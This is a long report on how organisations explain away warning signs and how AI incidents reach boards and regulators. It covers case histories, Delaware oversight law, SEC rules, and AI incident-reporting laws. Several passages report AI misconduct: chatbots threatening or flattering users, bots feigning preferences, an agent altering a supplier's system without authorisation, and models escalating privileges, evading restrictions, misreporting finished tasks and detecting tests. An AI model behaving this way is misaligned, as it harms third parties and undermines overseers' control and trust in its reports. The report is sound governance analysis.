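The sociologist Diane Vaughan later studied the records and interviewed many of those involved. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she calls what happened the "normalisation of deviance", meaning that people come to accept a departure from what they expected and then use it as the standard for judging the next one. At NASA the same steps recurred: signs of danger appeared, officials acknowledged a greater risk, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew.

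Vaughan argues that the signals looked less clear at the time than they did afterwards. Flights with damage were often followed by flights without any, the record cold of January 1985 seemed unlikely to return, and by late 1985 damage had become routine. She therefore rejects the idea that managers knowingly broke rules and gambled with lives. The Presidential Commission criticised them more harshly, and its evidence about missing warnings supports some of that criticism. An organisation can replace reckless managers, but if Vaughan is right, careful new managers following the same procedures could make the same decision.

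### The ozone readings from Nimbus-7

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen sharply in spring. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole continent since 1978, so people wondered why NASA had not reported the drop first. *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, gives the popular answer, which is that scientists had programmed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found the low values only when they went back to the full record.

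Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, tried to find the source of this story and printed a reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone team. McPeters wrote that the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, because nobody had reliably measured a value that low, but it never threw data away. In mid-1984, when the team processed the data for October 1983, the number of flags suddenly rose, and staff investigated.

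RealClimate (2017), a website run by climate scientists, gives a similar account. The team first suspected the instrument and checked it against the only ground station whose data they could get, at the South Pole. The station reported a normal value of about 300 units. Nobody knew yet that its staff had used the wrong wavelengths. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, say that in October 1984 new readings from the station confirmed the satellite's. The team submitted a summary to a conference that December, five months before the British paper appeared.

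McPeters blames the myth on a colleague who gave a wrong answer in a television interview. The myth is partly true, since Bhartia and McPeters acknowledge a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica. Their method relied on standard ozone profiles with totals between 200 and 650 units and could not process values far outside that range until the team extended it. These accounts come from people defending their own work and differ on whether the problem emerged in June or July. But the conference summary and the later withdrawal of the South Pole data support them on the main point.

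The two groups might have connected their evidence earlier. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British scientists, wrote to a NASA centre asking whether satellite data could confirm his low readings. Staff there forwarded the letter to a colleague, but there is no record that it reached the centre that handled the satellite data. Even if it had, that centre could not have answered at once, because its processing was about nine months behind.

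The NASA team kept the doubtful readings, noticed them and checked them against an independent source. That source was wrong, which delayed the team by a few months and shows that organisations can be late even when they follow a sensible procedure.

### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. In one, it urged Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, to leave his wife. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

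Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot under the name Sydney before launch, including in India. In November 2022, a user complained on the company's support forum that the chatbot was misbehaving. The user copied in several rude replies, including one in which the chatbot said that reporting it would be useless because nobody would listen. The writer and cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to the post after the launch. It isn't publicly known whether anyone responsible for the launch had read it.

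Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review new releases. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported claims by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports of strange behaviour and did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model. It then confirmed that some had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, but said the board approved them later.

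The reasons for that approval are not public, so outsiders cannot know which explanation the board accepted, or whether it considered the complaints at all. After the launch, Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and on February 17 it limited them to five exchanges. The limit reduced the problem but left the cause of the model's hostility unexplained. Microsoft changed the product about twelve weeks after the forum post, and only once it had been publicly embarrassed.

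### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains OpenAI's mistaken decision to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including harmful ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the test and trial results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

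OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped make the model more flattering. People often like flattery, so a trial that measured whether users liked the model was unlikely to reveal the problem. The testers' impressions were less precise but did not depend on user approval. OpenAI later said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement.

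### How the explanations lasted

Each delay in the table runs from the first anomaly until the people responsible changed their view. For Challenger, the delay starts with the first damage in flight.

| Case | First anomaly | Explanation accepted | Who knew | Delay | What changed minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Burn in Marietta | Overdose impossible; later, a faulty switch | Separate hospitals; AECL knew of several cases | 10 months | A physicist reproduced the fault |
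| Davis-Besse | Stuck valve, pumps cut back | Operators acted correctly | Engineers at the manufacturer | 18 months | Three Mile Island |
| Challenger | Eroded O-ring | Damage within a safe margin | Thiokol and Marshall; top managers only in part | 4 years | Loss of the shuttle |
| Nimbus-7 | Very low ozone readings | Possible instrument fault | NASA's ozone team; separately, British scientists | About 4 months | Correct ground readings |
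| Bing | Hostile replies to test users | Not public | Test users; the safety board, according to Kokotajlo | 12 weeks | Publicity after launch |
| GPT-4o | Testers' unease | Good test results outweighed it | Testers and those deciding on release | Days after release | Users' complaints |

Most of the explanations were plausible and suggested a small, local repair. AECL found real weaknesses in its switches, and the shuttle's putty did have holes. Fixing a real defect made it easier to stop looking for others. AECL also treated its failure to reproduce the Tyler fault as evidence that the machine was safe, but its engineers hadn't typed fast enough to trigger it. Failure to reproduce an anomaly is weak evidence of safety unless the people trying know which conditions matter.

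Evidence that would have been alarming if collected in one place was often spread over several. Each hospital with a Therac-25 had one strange burn to explain, and the manufacturer, AECL, was in the best position to compare them. Yet AECL told Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar cases. Leveson and Turner point to AECL's lack of any procedure for following up reports of suspected accidents, rather than to deliberate concealment.

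People trusted numbers too much, and not only at OpenAI. AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, but it left out programming errors. Thiokol's limit of 0.090 inches assumed that the ring had already sealed. Both figures were precise but covered only part of the risk that people needed to assess.

People also took survival as proof of safety. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe flight made the next seem less risky. Seven shuttle flights had returned safely with damage in the joints between booster segments, the type of joint that failed on Challenger. Even if one in ten flights with such damage ended in disaster, the chance of seven safe returns in a row would be 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. So no one could tell from the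 record whether the risk was tolerable or dreadful. The reply to Kelly after Davis-Besse relied on a single good outcome, with the reactor at 9% power.

### Why these cases cannot say how often anomalies matter

Nearly all these cases are famous because they ended badly, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 anomalies, of which 10 are dangerous. Its staff explain away 90% of the harmless ones and half of the dangerous ones, and each dangerous anomaly they dismiss leads to a disaster. A historian who studies the five disasters will find a dismissed warning before each one. But the staff dismissed 8,996 anomalies, so only about 1 in 1,800 dismissals led to disaster.

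If 1,000 of the anomalies had been dangerous, the historian would again find an ignored warning before every disaster, but about 1 in 17 dismissals would have led to disaster. The two organisations' histories would look alike, although the organisations should behave very differently.

A collection of disasters leaves out the cases that didn't end in one. NASA and Thiokol managers made a similar error the night before the Challenger launch. To judge whether cold damaged the O-rings, they compared only the flights that had damage, and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights too. Damage had occurred on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was less than 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the strength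 of the evidence, because someone chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but most of the information was in the flights the managers had left out.

Hindsight also makes outcomes seem more predictable than they were. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, and thought they would have seen it coming. Readers who know about the Challenger accident are in the same position. One senior NASA official recalled that before the accident, the boosters seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

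Documents from the time partly guard against hindsight bias, because they show that these warnings were clear before the accidents. Dunn's memo came before Three Mile Island, and in July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in writing that a failed joint could kill people. But historians have had much less reason to look for alarming memos that turned out to be wrong, so these cases do not show how much a manager should have trusted such a memo.

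Some anomalies look stranger than any of these and are harmless. In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published an experiment in which pairs of chatbots bargained over books, hats and balls. The training rewarded good deals but not normal English, and when both bots kept learning from each other, their messages turned into repetitive strings of words. The researchers prevented this by holding one bot's language fixed while the other learned. Some news outlets then reported that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented its own language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called such coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that changing an experiment is different from shutting down an AI.

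The Facebook researchers had also explained their anomaly away, and they were right. Their explanation implied that the bots would keep to English if the training changed, and when it changed, the bots did. AECL's switch theory never passed a comparable test. The strangeness of the output was a poor guide to its importance. The same researchers reported that their bots sometimes pretended to want an item so they could give it up later, which matters more for safety but attracted less attention.

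The same fault can be harmless in one setting and deadly in another. The software error that killed the patients in Tyler was also in an older machine, the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 had been blowing fuses for years whenever new students practised on it, because separate safety circuits stopped the beam. A physicist worked out the cause only after hearing about the Therac-25. Someone who judged the anomaly by its consequences in Chicago would have called it a nuisance.

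The cases are good evidence of how people come to dismiss a real warning, and of checks that might have helped. They are almost no help in estimating how many warnings are real. Outside records can't supply that number either. According to a government study that Leveson and Turner cite, the US Food and Drug Administration knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals.

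An operator could estimate the number by properly investigating a random sample of the anomalies it has dismissed. If it examined 300 and found nothing serious, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of its dismissals were serious mistakes. For the purchasing company in the earlier example, an alert was worth investigating if the chance of a real intrusion exceeded 1 in 1,000, so it would need to examine about 3,000 dismissed alerts and find no real intrusions.

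## Telling senior management and the board

Once an operator decides to investigate an anomaly, someone has to decide who above the investigators should be told. Directors cannot read every alert. The purchasing company in the earlier example gets 1,018 a month, and its board may meet only every few weeks. But any manager a warning passes through can stop it. If three managers in a chain each pass on four out of five serious warnings, only about half reach the board (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%).

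### Who should hear what

It helps to sort events by the decisions they may require from the incident lead (the person running the response), the chief executive and the directors. Only the directors can easily question the chief executive's judgement. The table applies this to the purchasing agent. The times are suggestions, not legal requirements.

| Event | Incident lead | Chief executive | Directors |
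|---|---|---|---|
| Agent drafts an odd message and does not send it | Same day | Weekly summary | Counted in the quarterly report |
| Agent sends the message, or repeats the behaviour | At once | Same day | Described in the quarterly report |
| Agent changes something on another company's system, even harmlessly | At once | Within an hour | Committee chair within a day |
| Someone is hurt, or staff cannot stop the agent | At once | At once | Whole board the same day |
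| A manager overrules advice to pause | At once | At once | Committee chair within a day |

Under the third row, a director gets a call even when nobody has been harmed, because the agent has already acted without authorisation on someone else's system and whether a dispatcher notices is partly luck. The last row covers disagreements that a chief executive may have settled personally, because the board would otherwise hear only from the person who won.

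The quarterly report should include how many anomalies staff opened, explained and put on watch, and how long the oldest open one has been open. It should also give the results of checking a random sample of dismissed cases, since the count of anomalies may fall only because staff have stopped looking. For serious cases, directors should be able to read the investigators' own memo, because a summary can omit an important warning. At NASA, a warning about cold weather was left out when an 18-page analysis was cut to one page.

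Teams also have to share information with each other. When OpenAI's leaders approved the response of July 6, 2026, they did not know about the agents' message board, which colleagues had already seen. An incident lead could prevent some of these gaps by asking other teams what they know before briefing the chief executive.

### What the companies' safety frameworks provide

The large developers publish safety frameworks that state how they will test and control dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse those decisions.

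Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives much of this work to a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 version, staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer, who regularly updated the board on substantial breaches. Complaints about the officer went to directors. The February 2026 version relies more on periodic risk reports. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, review response plans, but sets out no route for them to report to the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

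These arrangements mostly take effect when a model crosses a capability threshold or someone breaks the policy. The purchasing agent's unsent message would meet neither condition, because it shows no new ability and the employee who found it broke no rule by leaving it alone. None of the three 2025 texts sets a deadline for telling directors about an unexplained action that harmed nobody. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that must be escalated, and this list could close part of the gap if it covers reports to the board as well as to security staff.

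Periodic reports can bring near misses to directors' attention, but slowly. Anthropic publishes its risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE, and a recent edition runs to 186 pages. In that edition, Anthropic raised its estimate of one risk from "very low" to "low". The risk is that a model with access to an organisation's systems would tamper with those systems or with the organisation's decisions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company attributed the change to recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The incidents changed its published estimate, but a director who relied on this report alone might not hear of them for months.

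### What OpenAI's board knew before November 2023

Even a board with strong formal powers depends on what executives tell it. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave her account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. She also said that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

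Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes a case closer to incident reporting. Altman told the board that the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one. Hagey also writes that nobody at a six-hour board meeting mentioned Microsoft's unapproved test in India, which Kokotajlo later described. Independent directors learned of it when an employee stopped one of them on the way out.

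OpenAI disputes the conclusion the former directors drew. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the company, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that the firm had found a breakdown of trust, and that Altman's removal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". The firm also concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, repeated these findings in reply to Toner, and Altman said he disagreed with her recollection.

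The two accounts are compatible on some points, since directors can lose trust in an executive over missing information without believing that any product is dangerous. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed each claim. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a modest research preview, and executives may not have thought its release needed the board's attention, which weakens it as evidence of concealment. A written rule about what directors must be told would have removed that excuse. The India test is the more serious example, because a safety step had been skipped and directors learned of it by chance.

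### The duty of oversight: Marchand and Boeing

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight for directors, beginning with the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting important risks, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignored its warnings. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just bad judgement, and most such cases fail early.

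*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker whose products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people in 2015. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. According to the shareholder's complaint, management had received repeated positive tests for listeria over the two previous years. The board's minutes contained no sign that directors had heard of them, although managers had passed on some favourable news about food safety. The board had no committee for the subject, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

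A lower court dismissed the case, partly because Blue Bell followed food-safety regulations and managers regularly briefed directors on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, and that following regulations did not show that directors had met their duty to make a good-faith effort to set up some way of monitoring food safety at board level.

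The Boeing case followed two crashes of the company's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that managers had no procedure for bringing safety concerns to directors. The board first held a call about the October crash more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. Directors accepted executives' assurances that the aircraft was safe.

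In September 2021 a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed the claims against the directors to proceed on both grounds: that they had set up no system for monitoring safety, and that they had failed to treat the first crash as a warning. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

One anomaly at Boeing resembles those at AI developers. In November 2016 the MAX's chief technical pilot told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator. His lawyers later said the simulator was at fault, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. The message may have been a false alarm about the aircraft, but a board with a safety committee could have asked how anyone had established that the simulator was at fault.

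Both rulings came before trial, when judges assume that the facts in a complaint are true, so neither court found that a director had broken the law. The judges relied heavily on documents that shareholders had obtained from the companies. Where the minutes didn't mention safety, the judges treated this as a sign that directors had not discussed it. In 2025 Delaware limited shareholders' requests mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers, so the contents of those records now matter more.

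### How far the duty reaches an AI developer

A company whose main product is AI models has much in common with Blue Bell. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI, so its directors would struggle to argue that model behaviour is a side issue. Alphabet's directors could argue more convincingly that any one model's behaviour is a matter for management, because Alphabet has many businesses.

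A case about the software company SolarWinds suggests a limit to directors' liability. In 2020 hackers used the company's products to reach its customers. Shareholders sued, complaining that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years, even though a committee was responsible for it. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but the company had broken no specific law and the board had a reporting system, however poor. Directors who set up an AI safety committee and then barely use it might also escape liability.

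As legislators write specific duties for AI developers, the difference between SolarWinds and Blue Bell matters less, because a board that ignores the risk of breaking a safety law is in a weaker position than one that misjudges a business risk. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also have duties, including reporting serious warning signs in their own areas upward. A head of safety who kept an agent's intrusion from the board could therefore face a claim even if the directors did not.

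The duty still gives little direct protection to the people an agent harms, because it is owed to the company and shareholders usually sue only after a large loss. No shareholder would sue just because the purchasing agent discarded a message. But if patients later fell ill, lawyers would search the board papers for that message.

### When investors must know

Under a test the US Supreme Court set in 1976, an event is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may not happen, the Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that companies should weigh the probability against the size of the effect; no fixed percentage determines materiality.

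Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). For a company of that size, a $2 million repair after an incident would cost about 0.01% of a quarter's revenue. If the same incident created a 5% chance that regulators would stop sales for three months, the expected revenue loss would be about $850 million. The finance department may therefore misjudge how serious the incident is if nobody explains what the agent did.

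Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a listed company must publish a notice on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material. If it learns of an intrusion on Monday and decides on Thursday that it is material, it has until the following Wednesday. The company cannot unreasonably delay the decision, and the SEC gives the example of deliberately postponing a meeting of the board committee that has to make it. The US Attorney General can allow the company to delay the notice for reasons of national security or public safety.

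The rule fits rogue agents badly because it covers unauthorised events that endanger a company's own information systems or the information in them. If a listed developer's agent breaks into a listed supplier's systems, the supplier might have to publish a notice, but the developer might not, because its own systems may not be in danger. However, the rule counts a series of related events as one incident, so a company cannot assess each intrusion separately and dismiss them all as too small to report.

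Investors may also have a claim over an event that harmed nobody. In 2018 Google found a fault in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data to outside developers. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the data. Legal staff warned senior executives that making the fault public would attract regulators' attention, and Alphabet said in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. After the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the fault, shareholders sued. A federal appeals court let part of the case proceed in 2021, reasoning that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred.

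### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. The filing describes some model incidents as having already happened. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* reports that four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had designed the tests, and a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. The sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours.

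In one case, an early version of a model, faced with an impossible task, used a password it had found to gain administrator rights on an outside system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and read a person's private information. Anthropic said it had notified those affected and found no evidence that the models had coordinated or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic did not name the organisations, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

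Hindustan Times also says that Anthropic had not previously disclosed the incidents. That is doubtful, because its own article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* had reported almost a month earlier that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had disclosed incidents in which agents hacked into other companies' systems. The filing may have added detail to some of those incidents.

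Anthropic also listed behaviour that may not have harmed anyone. Diario Popular mentions models that got around network restrictions, gave themselves permissions, or declared tasks finished without checking the results. The company warned that its indicators can lag, so it might notice a sharp acceleration in its models' development only afterwards. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that an earlier draft said models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits what the tests can show. Managers should give the board the same caveat when they report that a model has passed a test.

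These passages are candid for such documents, but they serve a different purpose from a report to directors. About 94 pages of risk factors protect a company partly by mentioning nearly everything. They do not show when Anthropic's directors learned of the four incidents or what questions the directors asked.

### What the White House Accord adds

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company promises internal controls, including some to stop its models from hacking other systems, and an internal team to check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls. An independent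 board committee will receive reports from the internal team and the auditor or evaluator, and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The committee's direct contact with the auditor is the most useful part, because directors could hear about a failed control from someone who does not work for the chief executive. A similar arrangement at Blue Bell might have brought the laboratory's listeria results to the board.

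But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. A company could choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. The agreement also sets no deadline for reports to the committee and does not say whether an "issue" includes an anomaly that harmed nobody. An auditor who checks that the monitors work might not look at the alerts that staff dismissed.

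Who sits on the board also matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake, elects four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company added the trust because the company's legal form lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that the trust works as a safety body and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trustees can judge how directors handled a warning only if someone tells them about it.

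### A board paper

The purchasing company could have sent the following paper to its board's safety committee the morning after the agent first changed a delivery date, before the second change delayed the clinic's medicine.

> **To the safety committee, from the incident lead. Thursday, March 19, 9 a.m.**
> At 3:40 p.m. yesterday, the company's AI purchasing agent entered a supplier's scheduling system without permission and moved another customer's delivery back by three days. The supplier restored the date that evening. Staff know of no harm, but they cannot yet explain the behaviour, and they do not know whether the agent changed anything else or whether other agents using the same model have done the same. The supplier is checking its schedule, and two engineers are searching the company's logs. On March 2 the agent had drafted a message asking for a similar delay, and on March 12 it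 sent one. Staff were wrong to dismiss the draft as a phrase copied from an old email without finding the email. I suspended the agent at 4:25 p.m. and two others using the same model at 6 p.m., and employees are placing orders by hand. The chief executive has postponed the model's release, planned for March 30. The head of product disagrees with the postponement, and her note is attached with the investigators' memo. I telephoned the supplier at 5:10 p.m. and the chief executive at 5:20 p.m. The supplier is contacting its customer, a clinic. Lawyers will advise by 2 p.m. today on whether the company must notify any authority. The company has made no public statement. The committee does not need to decide anything today. The agents will stay off until the committee's chair has seen an explanation that fits the logs and a test that could have disproved it. I will report again at noon on Friday,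 March 20, whether or not staff have found the cause, and will telephone the chair sooner if anyone has been harmed or another changed record turns up.

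## Working out whether the law requires a report

According to the board paper, lawyers would advise by 2 p.m. on whether the purchasing company had to notify an authority. They would first ask five questions about each law that might apply.

1. Does the law cover the company?
2. Does it cover the model at this stage, for example before release?
3. Does the event fit one of the law's categories?
4. When did the clock start, and when does it run out?
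5. Who receives the report?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the company does not have to report under that law, though it may still choose to tell someone. The answers are often unclear because legislators in California and the European Union wrote their rules before any developer had disclosed an event like the Hugging Face breach.

### California's SB 53

California's law has been in force since January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, shows that it covers frontier developers, including those that have only begun training a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Computing used for later fine-tuning counts toward that threshold. Several of the law's duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, but all frontier developers must report incidents. A company that only buys access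 to a model has no duties under the law. If the purchasing company had licensed its agent from someone else, the developer would have to file any required report, while the purchasing company would hold most of the logs.

The duty can apply before a developer releases a model. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

The event must be a "critical safety incident", which the statute limits to four types:

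- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

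A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

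Three of the four types therefore require actual harm. If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under this law unless someone was hurt. The fourth type can apply before any harm, but only if all its conditions are met. The statute does not define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques".

Developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If an agent has not yet hurt anyone but is about to, the event will usually qualify only under the deception clause. This statute might therefore not require the operator to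 alert anyone, although no sensible operator would wait.

The initial report can be short, and the developer can amend it later. The form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the event involved internal use. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidentially. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and Cal OES will publish only anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027.

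Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. An event below the reporting threshold might still appear in a summary if the developer thinks it changes the assessment.

### What New York and Illinois change

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), both use California's definition of a critical safety incident and keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

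New York allows 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts that period when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second trigger, a company could extend its deadline by delaying its determination. If engineers have the facts on Monday and lawyers classify the event on Friday, a cautious company counts from Monday and reports by Thursday. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about the starting date.

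Reports go to DIGIT, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that the office opened its portal on November 10, 2026, and that a 24-hour warning to the police or another authority does not replace the 72-hour report. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* confirms that frontier developers in general must report incidents, while only large ones must register.

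New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. That could exclude an unreleased model used only in California, but the law might apply if a few employees ran the model from a New York office.

Illinois also allows 72 hours to report. A summary of these laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general as recipients. From 2028, large developers in Illinois will also need a yearly independent audit, which will check whether they followed required procedures but not whether their models are safe.

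### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", and Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company that builds a hiring tool on its own advanced model could have both duties and would send each report to a different recipient.

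Article 55 usually applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, although the European Commission's AI Office can exempt a model above that figure or include one below it. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026.

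The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds serious cybersecurity breaches. As METR summarises it, signatories report within:

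- 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The time limit for the first report runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so the company can investigate a strange event for weeks before then. Once it has reported, it must update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports include the root cause and the chain of events, which is far more than California's form requires. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

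Article 73 gives providers 2 days to report incidents involving critical infrastructure and widespread infringements, 10 days to report deaths, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. They report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. These deadlines are outer limits, and a provider has to report as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. It can send an incomplete report first. Companies that use a high-risk system also have to inform its provider and the authorities of serious incidents they find.

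The 2026 Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on August 2, 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and its starting date of August 2, 2026, does not appear to have moved. But the postponed rules include the ones that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 will have little practical effect until they apply. The Commission's September 2025 guidance on the article was a consultation draft, so its examples are not settled.
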